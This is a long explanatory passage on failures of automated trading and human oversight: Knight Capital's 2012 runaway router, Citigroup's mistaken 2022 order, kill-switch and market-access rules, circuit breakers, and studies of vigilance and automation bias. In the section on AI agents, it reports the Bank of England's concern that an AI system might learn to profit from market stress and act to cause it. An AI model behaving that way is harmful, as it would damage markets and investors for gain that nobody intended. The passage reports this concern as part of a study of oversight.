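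Knight's staff did not need to find the fault before disconnecting the router, but they spent the time they had on a diagnosis that they could have made afterwards. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, somebody would have had to decide on the spot to cut off a major broker's router, based on a screen that lagged. Each minute of delay added nearly $150 million of unwanted positions on average and eventually cost Knight about $10 million, but waiting another minute may have seemed less risky than disconnecting the router.

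### The limit that stopped nothing

When the router finally stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of 80 stocks than it had sold. In another 74 stocks it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. Together the positions came to about $6.65 billion, built up over 45 minutes:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

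The account where these positions collected already had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which counts long and short positions together, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If it had, the limit would have stopped orders in about one second at the average pace. The real pace probably varied a good deal, and the failed repair would have raised it partway through, but even at a tenth of the average, orders would have stopped within about eight seconds.

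Such a low limit might also have tripped on ordinary days, since the account held positions from several sources, and every false alarm would have interrupted customers' trading. But Knight could have set the limit fifty times higher, at $100 million, and it would still have tripped after about 41 seconds. One of the firm's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

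Knight lost $460 million on the positions, about 7% of their total size. The long and short positions were nearly equal, so a rise or fall in the whole market would have made little difference to Knight. Most of the loss probably came from Knight's own trades moving prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. A firm that drives a price up by buying then has to sell without its own buying to support the price.

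If somebody had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would have held about $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming they had built up at the average pace. A loss in the same proportion would have been about $51 million. The loss would probably have been even smaller, because five minutes of trading would have moved prices less than 45 minutes did.

Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011. One of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other programs could send mistaken orders for other reasons.

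### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading arm had the opposite problem when a person made a mistake and the programs carried it out. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created an order to sell about $444 billion of shares.

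The trader did check the total, but in a field that relied on a price feed, and the feed was down that morning. The software used −1 as the price instead and displayed −58,000,000. The trader, who was expecting to see 58 million, clicked "Execute". (Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.)

At 8:56 a pop-up box showed 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, and the rest as "soft blocks", which a trader can override. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down. A warning at the bottom of the list concerned the total value of the order, but it showed only that the value could not be found for lack of market data. The trader overrode the soft warnings. A second box then showed the value of the remaining order,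 about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected more, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The selling algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
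| The algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Hard blocks and automatic suspensions stopped more than $400 billion of the order without anyone having to understand it. The selling algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so most of what the controls had let through was still unsold when the trader cancelled.

The staff responsible for monitoring trading did much worse. Within six seconds, the trading system had produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally handled them was on scheduled leave, and the team covering for it did not pass them on. As European share prices fell, the covering team rang other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why, but did not at first connect the fall to an order from their own firm. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended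 orders. That team emailed its colleagues at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied. Several of these warnings never reached the people who might have acted on them, so research on attention can explain only part of the failure.

The trader found the mistake more or less by chance at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded a client's trade properly. The trader saw a short position of $800 million that was growing rapidly. Finding and cancelling the order took several attempts, and the cancellation went through at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after the selling had begun. At its average pace, the algorithm sold about $350 million of shares in the three and a half minutes after the trader noticed the position.

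Within five minutes of the start, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

A hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the episode. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, and the London desk got the same limit eleven days after the mistake. That limit still allows large errors, since $4 billion is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A tighter limit would catch more mistakes but also block more genuine orders, which gives firms a reason to loosen it. Citigroup had already loosened another control, which suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold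 from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistaken order.

### Limits that firms set for themselves

The United States already had a rule against errors like Knight's. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which traders call the market access rule. It covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar platform, including those that let customers trade through their connection. They must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with a mistaken price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The firm must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that it complies.

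The rule took effect in July 2011, a year before Knight's loss. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm complied. But its assessment mostly listed Knight's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

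European law also requires a kill switch, a control that immediately cuts one firm or program off from the market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires a firm that uses trading algorithms to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm may use a combination of switches and procedures, provided that a single decision can withdraw all its unexecuted orders.

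Cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo completed trades. It also achieves little if the program keeps sending new orders, so the regulation separately requires arrangements for shutting programs down. The shutdown must not itself disrupt the market, which is difficult when many firms withdraw at once, as they did on 6 May 2010.

A kill switch would have helped Knight only if somebody had decided to use it, but the regulation also requires automatic controls. These include limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Firms must also have a "throttle" that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. Almost any sensible throttle would have tripped long before 19,000 trades for one customer order. However, Knight did not know that Power Peg was running, so a throttle attached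 only to the programs it knew about might have missed it. The safest place for such a check is the last point before orders leave the firm, where the SEC found Knight's controls inadequate.

Monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds of an event. At its average pace, Knight would have built up about $12 million of unwanted positions in that time. An alert at that point would have kept the total far below the $6.65 billion Knight reached, provided that somebody read it and had permission to act on it.

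### How well firms comply

The British evidence is fairly encouraging. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all of them had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many applied these controls at their own gateway, so that an order breaching a limit could not leave the firm. The weaknesses were mostly in the paperwork and the division of responsibility. Some firms had not settled who was in charge of particular controls, or had no formal procedure for releasing new algorithms. Release procedures matter because Knight's loss began with a release that nobody was required to check. The regulator later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had used attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm, with two of the ten.

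The sample was small and did not include banks such as Citigroup. Although the FCA followed up with data requests and meetings, it began with the firms' self-assessments, and Knight had also assessed itself favourably.

EU regulators carried out a joint review in 2024 in response to what they call the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, evidently the fall that accompanied Citigroup's order. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built controls into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". Its non-binding advice addresses several of the weaknesses at Citigroup and Knight. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a large order. Overriding a soft block should take some effort,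 such as retyping the order. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to an algorithm, including one that uses AI, can add up to a large, untested change.

ESMA expects firms whose programs split up orders to compare the running total of the small orders with the size of the original, so they can catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. Power Peg had a counter for this purpose until Knight moved it in 2005.

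## Do automatic pauses protect markets better than people do?

A firm's own limits can stop a program like Knight's, but no single firm can stop a fall in which hundreds of others are selling or withdrawing. Exchanges can, and many use circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when prices move too far. These react faster than any person could. But a pause helps only if someone willing to trade in the other direction arrives before it ends, and the record on that is mixed.

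The New York Stock Exchange used to rely more on people. In 2010, when a share's price moved too fast, the exchange switched the share from automatic to slower, partly manual trading so that floor staff could look for buyers. During the crash on 6 May, other exchanges kept trading at full speed, and sell orders went to them instead. The exchanges later disagreed about whether this had made the crash worse. The automatic pauses that US regulators approved in 2012 follow a formula and apply on every exchange at once.

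### Brakes for the whole market

US exchanges first adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the current breakers respond to falls in the S&P 500 from its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading in shares and share options for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow. The flash crash that year fell just short of it, but today's 7% rule would probably have stopped the crash.

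Futures have their own automatic pauses and price limits, and some pauses are very short, like the five-second one in 2010. The Chicago exchange used to let the E-mini fall by no more than 5% overnight, but in October 2020 it widened the limit to 7% to match the first threshold for halting shares. It also now reopens futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a price to go by.

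### One share through a halt

Market-wide breakers don't protect a share that collapses alone. US exchanges use price bands for that, under a scheme called limit up–limit down. For large companies and many funds, the bands are normally 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. For most other shares the bands are 10% above and below, and for very cheap shares they are wider.

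If a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the last five minutes, exchanges may not trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. A large sale might use up the buy orders until the cheapest shares on offer cost $23.75 and nobody will pay that much. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel their orders, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the shares declares a five-minute pause, and all the other exchanges have to stop trading them too.

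The pause ends with an auction, like the one that reopened the E-mini in 2010, at the price that matches the most shares. Suppose the listing exchange has these orders:

| Selling | Buying |
|---|---|
| 500 shares at any price | 300 shares at up to $24.00 |
| 200 shares at $23.50 or more | 400 shares at up to $23.50 |
| | 500 shares at up to $23.00 |

At $23.50, sellers offer 700 shares and buyers want 700. All of them trade at that price, and ordinary trading resumes with new bands.

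NYSE's *Amendment 12 Overview* describes the auction's own price limits, called collars. After a fall, the lower collar starts 5% below the band that stopped trading, here at about $22.56. If the best serious bids were only $21.50, the first auction would fail. The exchange would then extend the pause by five minutes and lower the collar by the same amount again, to about $21.38, and the auction could go ahead. A fall that might have taken one second would take ten minutes, but the halt wouldn't hold the share at an artificial price for long.

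Trading usually doesn't pause when a share reaches a band. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), US shares and funds entered the 15-second state 97,195 times that year, but only 10,763 pauses followed. In roughly eight out of nine cases, somebody bought the shares or cancelled the orders in time. Few people could do that for a share they weren't already watching, so programs presumably did most of it.

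The bands would have blocked the penny trades of May 2010, so nobody would have had to choose afterwards which ones to cancel. They are less useful against a slower fall, because they move with the price. If a share loses 1% of its starting price every minute, its five-minute average stays only about two and a half points above the price. After twenty minutes the share has lost a fifth of its value without touching the band. If the whole market fell like that, the market-wide breaker would halt trading after seven minutes, but a single share could go on falling.

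### A thousand halts in one day

The bands performed worst on 24 August 2015. Chinese shares had plunged overnight, and US shares opened sharply lower. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. The S&P 500 fell by a little over 5%, too little to trigger a market-wide halt.

Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the fund costs $95 and the basket is worth $100, they buy the fund and sell the shares in the basket. That morning many of those shares had opened late or were themselves halted, so the firms could not value the baskets or sell them. Many firms stopped trading the funds. Some funds then fell by a third or more, although the shares they held had lost far less, and these falls caused further halts.

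The exchanges spent the next two years fixing their circuit breakers. In July 2016 they changed how they set the first price band of the day for a share that opens without a trade, which cut unnecessary pauses by about 75%, according to NYSE. Two months later they ended a fault that had let shares trade briefly without bands after a reopening. They also barred other exchanges from resuming trade in a share while its listing exchange was still trying to set an auction price. Circuit breakers are programs too, and people had to find and fix these faults afterwards, when they had time.

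### Four days in China and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and dropped it after four trading days. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. The index fell through both thresholds on Monday 4 January. On Thursday it reached the first within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, it reached the second within a minute or two, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and partly blamed a "magnet effect".

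The magnet effect is a rush to sell before a halt. Suppose an investor plans to sell some shares over an afternoon. The index is down 4.5%, and a halt at 5% may soon be followed by an early close at 7%. Anyone who waits may be stuck with the shares overnight, so the investor sells at once, and if enough others do the same, they trigger the halt they feared. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so sellers who came back after the first halt had good reason to hurry. But the currency was also weakening that week, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Either could have caused heavy selling even without a circuit breaker.

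The magnet effect makes sense in theory. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described it in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), and a later model by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, implies that a breaker can make its own threshold more likely to be reached. Evidence from real markets is less consistent. In Taiwan, where shares had a daily price limit, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices sped up clearly as they approached the upper limit but only weakly as they approached the lower one, which doesn't look much like panic selling. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into an auction of about five minutes. Perhaps traders rush when they expect to be locked out for the rest of the day, but not when the wait is short. That would fit China too, but three countries are too few to confirm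 it.

### March 2020

Before the pandemic, the US market-wide circuit breaker had tripped only once, in 1997, according to Sidley's *2020 hindsight*. In March 2020 it tripped four times in eight trading days, each time after a 7% fall. The times and closing figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
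|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed lower than it had been when the halt began. This is a weak objection to the breaker, since investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, and a breaker isn't meant to keep prices up. The market never fell the 13% that would have triggered another halt, although it came close on 16 March.

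The working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges that ran the halts, with advisers from large trading firms. A study by the exchanges' trade group reached a similar conclusion. According to Investment Executive, the study found that, on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative once trading resumed, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. Nobody can say how the same mornings would have gone without a halt.

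The trade group's study also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which Global Trading described as inconsistent with a magnet effect. But March 2020 is a poor test of that effect. On the 16th, the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions, so traders had no time to rush to trade before the halt. Only the halt on the 18th followed hours of ordinary trading.

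### Ten halts in South Korea

South Korea halts its main share market for 20 minutes when the KOSPI index falls 8% from the previous close. This circuit breaker tripped on 6 November 2026 for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

These were not flash crashes. On 23 June investors across Asia were selling AI and technology shares, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul*. Three days later investors were taking profits in large technology companies, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Xinhua's *South Korea's KOSPI, KOSDAQ trigger circuit breaker after plunging over 8 pct* (2026) reported that the main market and the smaller, technology-heavy KOSDAQ both fell by more than 8% on 15 October. The November halt came three minutes after the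 opening, but US technology shares had fallen overnight, so investors had had all night to decide to sell.

In a flash crash, buyers exist but cannot get their orders in fast enough, and a pause gives them time. In a broad sell-off, traders already have enough time, so a pause helps less. By late morning on 23 November, the KOSPI stood about 22% below its close on the day before the November halt. The halts did not change many investors' minds, though they may have prevented some panic or mistaken orders.

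South Korea also has a pause that applies only to program trading, which Koreans call a "sidecar". If futures on the KOSPI 200 index fall by at least 5% for at least a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes while other trading continues, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The exchange used it at 9:34 on 6 November, about ten minutes after trading resumed, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). A sidecar makes sense if programs are driving the fall, but otherwise it may remove some of the buyers, as the firms' own pauses did in New York in 2010.

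### Slowing trading instead of stopping it

Circuit breakers leave trading at full speed until something goes wrong. Some exchanges and economists would rather slow it down all the time. The US exchange IEX runs its connection through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. This "speed bump" gives the exchange time to update certain customers' orders before a faster trader can take advantage of an old price. The delay is too short for people to act in, since a trader who needs one second to react would need a delay nearly 3,000 times as long.

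Other speed bumps delay only the orders that would trade immediately, so that market makers can cancel their offers first. This lets market makers offer better prices, but the offers are less dependable because market makers may cancel them after somebody has tried to accept them.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They note that exchanges process orders one at a time. If the price of the E-mini jumps, every market maker's offer to sell a fund that tracks the same index becomes too cheap. Each market maker tries to cancel its offer while many fast traders try to buy at the old price, and the exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. A market maker racing against nine equally fast rivals loses nine times out of ten. It covers these losses by charging all its customers slightly more, and market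 makers and fast traders all spend money on faster connections.

Budish and colleagues would collect orders and match them in an auction, for example every tenth of a second, at a single price. Being slightly faster would then rarely matter:

share of the time in which extra speed helps = speed advantage ÷ time between auctions

If shares traded in auctions held every tenth of a second, a trader who was a tenth of a millisecond faster than the rest would have an advantage only when news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, or 0.1% of the time. If several traders spotted an offer that was too cheap, they would have to outbid one another, and the market maker would get a fair price. Using British data, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) found that races to trade first made up about a fifth of trading in large companies' shares, and estimated that ending them would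 cut the cost of trading by about 17%.

One practical objection to frequent auctions is that if a single exchange adopts them while the others trade continuously, many customers will prefer the exchanges where they can trade at once. Exchanges also earn money from selling fast connections, so they have little reason to switch first. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds until March 2020, when it moved to continuous trading. Frequent auctions also make it harder to buy in one market and sell in another at the same moment, since neither trade is certain until its auction takes place.

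Auctions every tenth of a second would also offer limited protection against a flash crash. The selling program of May 2010 would still have sold its 75,000 contracts to the same few buyers, but in a long series of small auctions. Other trading programs would have slightly more time to respond, but a tenth of a second is too short for a person to intervene. Auctions several minutes apart would give people a real chance to intervene, but they would also make every investor wait on ordinary days, which is a large burden to impose for protection against a few crashes.

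### Trading through the night

US exchanges plan to open for share trading up to 23 hours a day, five days a week, from Sunday 6 December 2026. Fewer people trade at night, and those who do offer smaller amounts, with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. The 2016 crash in sterling happened during these quieter hours.

The daytime rules would work badly in these conditions, so the exchanges have designed simpler ones. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), most shares will have fixed price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., based on the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band will be 20% below the lower of these prices, and the upper band 20% above the higher. Reaching a band will not trigger an automatic pause. The listing exchange may decide to halt the share, but trading in it then stays halted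 for the rest of the night. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the letter proposing the plan, explains that the exchange group expected too few traders at first for a reopening auction to work well.

At night, when the fewest people are watching, the US system goes back to relying on somebody's judgement. The system also risks showing false prices. Suppose a share closes at $100 and last trades at $95 in the evening, which puts the lower band at $76. At 10 p.m. the company admits to a fraud, and investors decide the share is worth $50. Nobody will pay $76, but the band prevents sales for less. Unless the exchange halts the share, the last trade, at $76 or more, may remain the latest price until 4 a.m. Clancy (2026) reports in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* that participants at a September SEC meeting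 on 24-hour trading warned that limits could leave shares at unrealistic values.

Nasdaq expects such cases to be rare. On one existing overnight platform, the bands would have affected less than 0.1% of trading volume. That platform already rejects orders about 20% away from the evening price, so the exchanges had to use trades that came close to that limit to estimate how many people would have traded beyond it. They plan to replace the fixed bands in 2027 with ones that move with the market.

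The overnight limits on shares and futures also don't match. The 7% and 13% market-wide breakers don't operate at night. If the E-mini falls by 7%, it can't fall any further, while individual shares can lose 20%. A similar mismatch seems to have made the sterling crash of 2016 worse. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, calls for coordinated rules outside regular hours, which would at least remove this mismatch.

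### AI agents that react alike

Regulators also worry that AI systems will trade in the same direction at the same time. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trades more alike. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund advised authorities to check whether their circuit breakers suit faster, AI-driven trading. The Bank of England said in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that an AI system might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely, without anyone intending it to.

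Experiments so far are somewhat less alarming. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the US Federal Reserve gave language models a task that economists had earlier given to finance professionals. Each participant receives a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier participants did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. Those who ignore their own hint and copy the others are herding. The models herded less than the professionals, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd.

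But the experiment gave the models different hints. Thousands of agents built on the same model and reading the same news would have no private hints. They could all reach the same conclusion and sell at once without copying one another. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), which simulated a market of such agents, raises this concern. The agents followed their instructions closely, even when this lost them money, so similar instructions could produce similar trades.

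A circuit breaker responds only to the price, so it would stop a crowd of AI agents as readily as a crowd of people. But if the agents reread the same news during the pause and reach the same conclusion again, the reopening auction will have many sellers and few buyers. A longer pause would help only if it brought in investors who think differently and have money to spend.

### Why markets can be paused at all

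A pause needs someone with the authority to impose it on everyone. US exchanges have that authority over their own markets, and common rules require them to use it together. The main currency market has no operator with that authority, so the halt in sterling futures in 2016 stopped only part of the trading.

Stopping must also be fairly safe. A short halt in trading rarely does much damage, because investors still own their shares and the companies carry on with their business. Some people do suffer, such as those who need cash urgently or cannot protect themselves against further losses, and the harm grows with the length of the halt. Hong Kong closed its stock exchange for the rest of the week after the crash of October 1987, and prices fell by about a third on the day it reopened. By contrast, an air-defence battery that stopped for even 15 minutes during an attack could let missiles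 through.

Exchanges can also cancel trades that happened before automatic protections took effect. In January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions for some shares, which then began trading before their price bands were in place. The exchange said in a statement published by Markets Media that it had declared some of these trades void. Cancelling trades repairs most of the harm, but someone who bought shares in a cancelled trade and has already sold them elsewhere must buy them again at the current price.

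## Why is it not enough to have someone watching?

Most automated systems have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt everything for a quarter of an hour. Their owners often rely instead on a human on the loop, a person who watches the system and can step in. Decades of experiments suggest that people do this badly. Their attention fades, they lose track of what the machine is doing, they need time to take over, and they tend to trust the machine's output. Several of these problems contributed to a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian.

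### Attention fades when little happens

In the Second World War, Allied aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. *Workload Transition* recounts that these observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* says Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a radar operator's shift.

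Mackworth's "Clock Test" used a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank dial in small jumps, one a second. Observers had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened only 12 times in each half hour of a two-hour session. A double jump was easy to see for anyone paying attention, but observers missed about 16% of them in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

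People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did.

This is awkward for designers, because a more reliable machine gives its supervisor fewer faults to find. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 with volunteers who flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system managed the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. But volunteers whose only task was to watch the engines caught almost all the failures, so people can monitor well, at least for a while, when they have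 nothing else to do.

### Losing track of a process that a machine runs

People also learn less about a process by watching it than by running it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can increase, rather than eliminate, problems with its human operators. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases without the practice that easier ones used to provide.

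Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive fifteen minutes to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over because of an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company uses a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check the computer's decisions as they are made. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

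Psychologists call this loss of understanding being "out of the loop". It can happen even when a person has enough time to stop the machine. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules, took over varying amounts of the decision. They compared five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. After the expert system failed, people who had relied on it more heavily took longer to decide for themselves. People working under full automation had noticed the facts of the situation about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to a shift from active to passive processing of information. If they are right, a better screen may not be enough, because the operators had already seen the information.

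### How long drivers need to take over

A supervisor who knows something is wrong still has to take control. Researchers have measured this most often with drivers of automated cars, usually in simulators.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. The car occasionally prompted them to resume control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been watching the road took a median of about 4.6 seconds, but individual times ranged from 2 to almost 26 seconds. Drivers who had been reading took a median of about 6.1 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 470 feet in 4.6 seconds and half a mile in 26.

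Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over from the automation. The averages from individual experiments ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

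For safety, the spread of drivers' takeover times matters more than the average. If a car gives its driver exactly the median takeover time, half of drivers will be too late. Drivers also need time to steady their steering after they take the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that this took 35 to 40 seconds in a simulator.

### Believing the machine

The supervisors in these experiments knew, or at least could have known, that they had to act. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can keep a person from looking for a problem at all.

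*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

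Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students put the aid's accuracy at about 82%, when it was 94%, so too much trust in the aid can't explain their errors.

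Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for the others. They got about 11 more ordinary events right, but about 6 fewer of the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid is worth having if all mistakes are equally bad, but not if a mistake on one of those 12 events does about twice as much harm as an ordinary one. In a system where one rare error could kill somebody, an aid could improve the average score and still make the system more dangerous.

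Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They were then usually shown an answer from an AI system or a human analyst, deliberately wrong in some rounds, and could change their own. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was about 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that those who know more understand its limits.

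But this measures how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right. In the practice rounds, the average respondent correctly identified 2.65 out of five aircraft, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) dealt with this problem by looking at wrong advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. They estimated that when the AI was wrong on the easier rounds, about 8% of cadets and 18% of the public changed their answer to match it. The cadets were much better at the task in practice, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for that. Military training may explain it, though the cadets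 took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because it probably includes many people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. They say they counted only cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their analysis includes 516 of the roughly 520 pieces of AI advice that the cadets received in all the easier rounds.

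### People who supervise AI agents

Programmers now supervise AI agents that write and change code by themselves. These programmers often have minutes or hours to check the work, so their mistakes show what can go wrong even without time pressure.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic test in two. In the other two, it passed the test but contained a hidden defect, such as not meeting a written requirement. The researchers had told all participants that the test covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

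The participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at four or five out of five, so asking them whether they were sure would not have revealed the problem. More experienced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners, but the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference.

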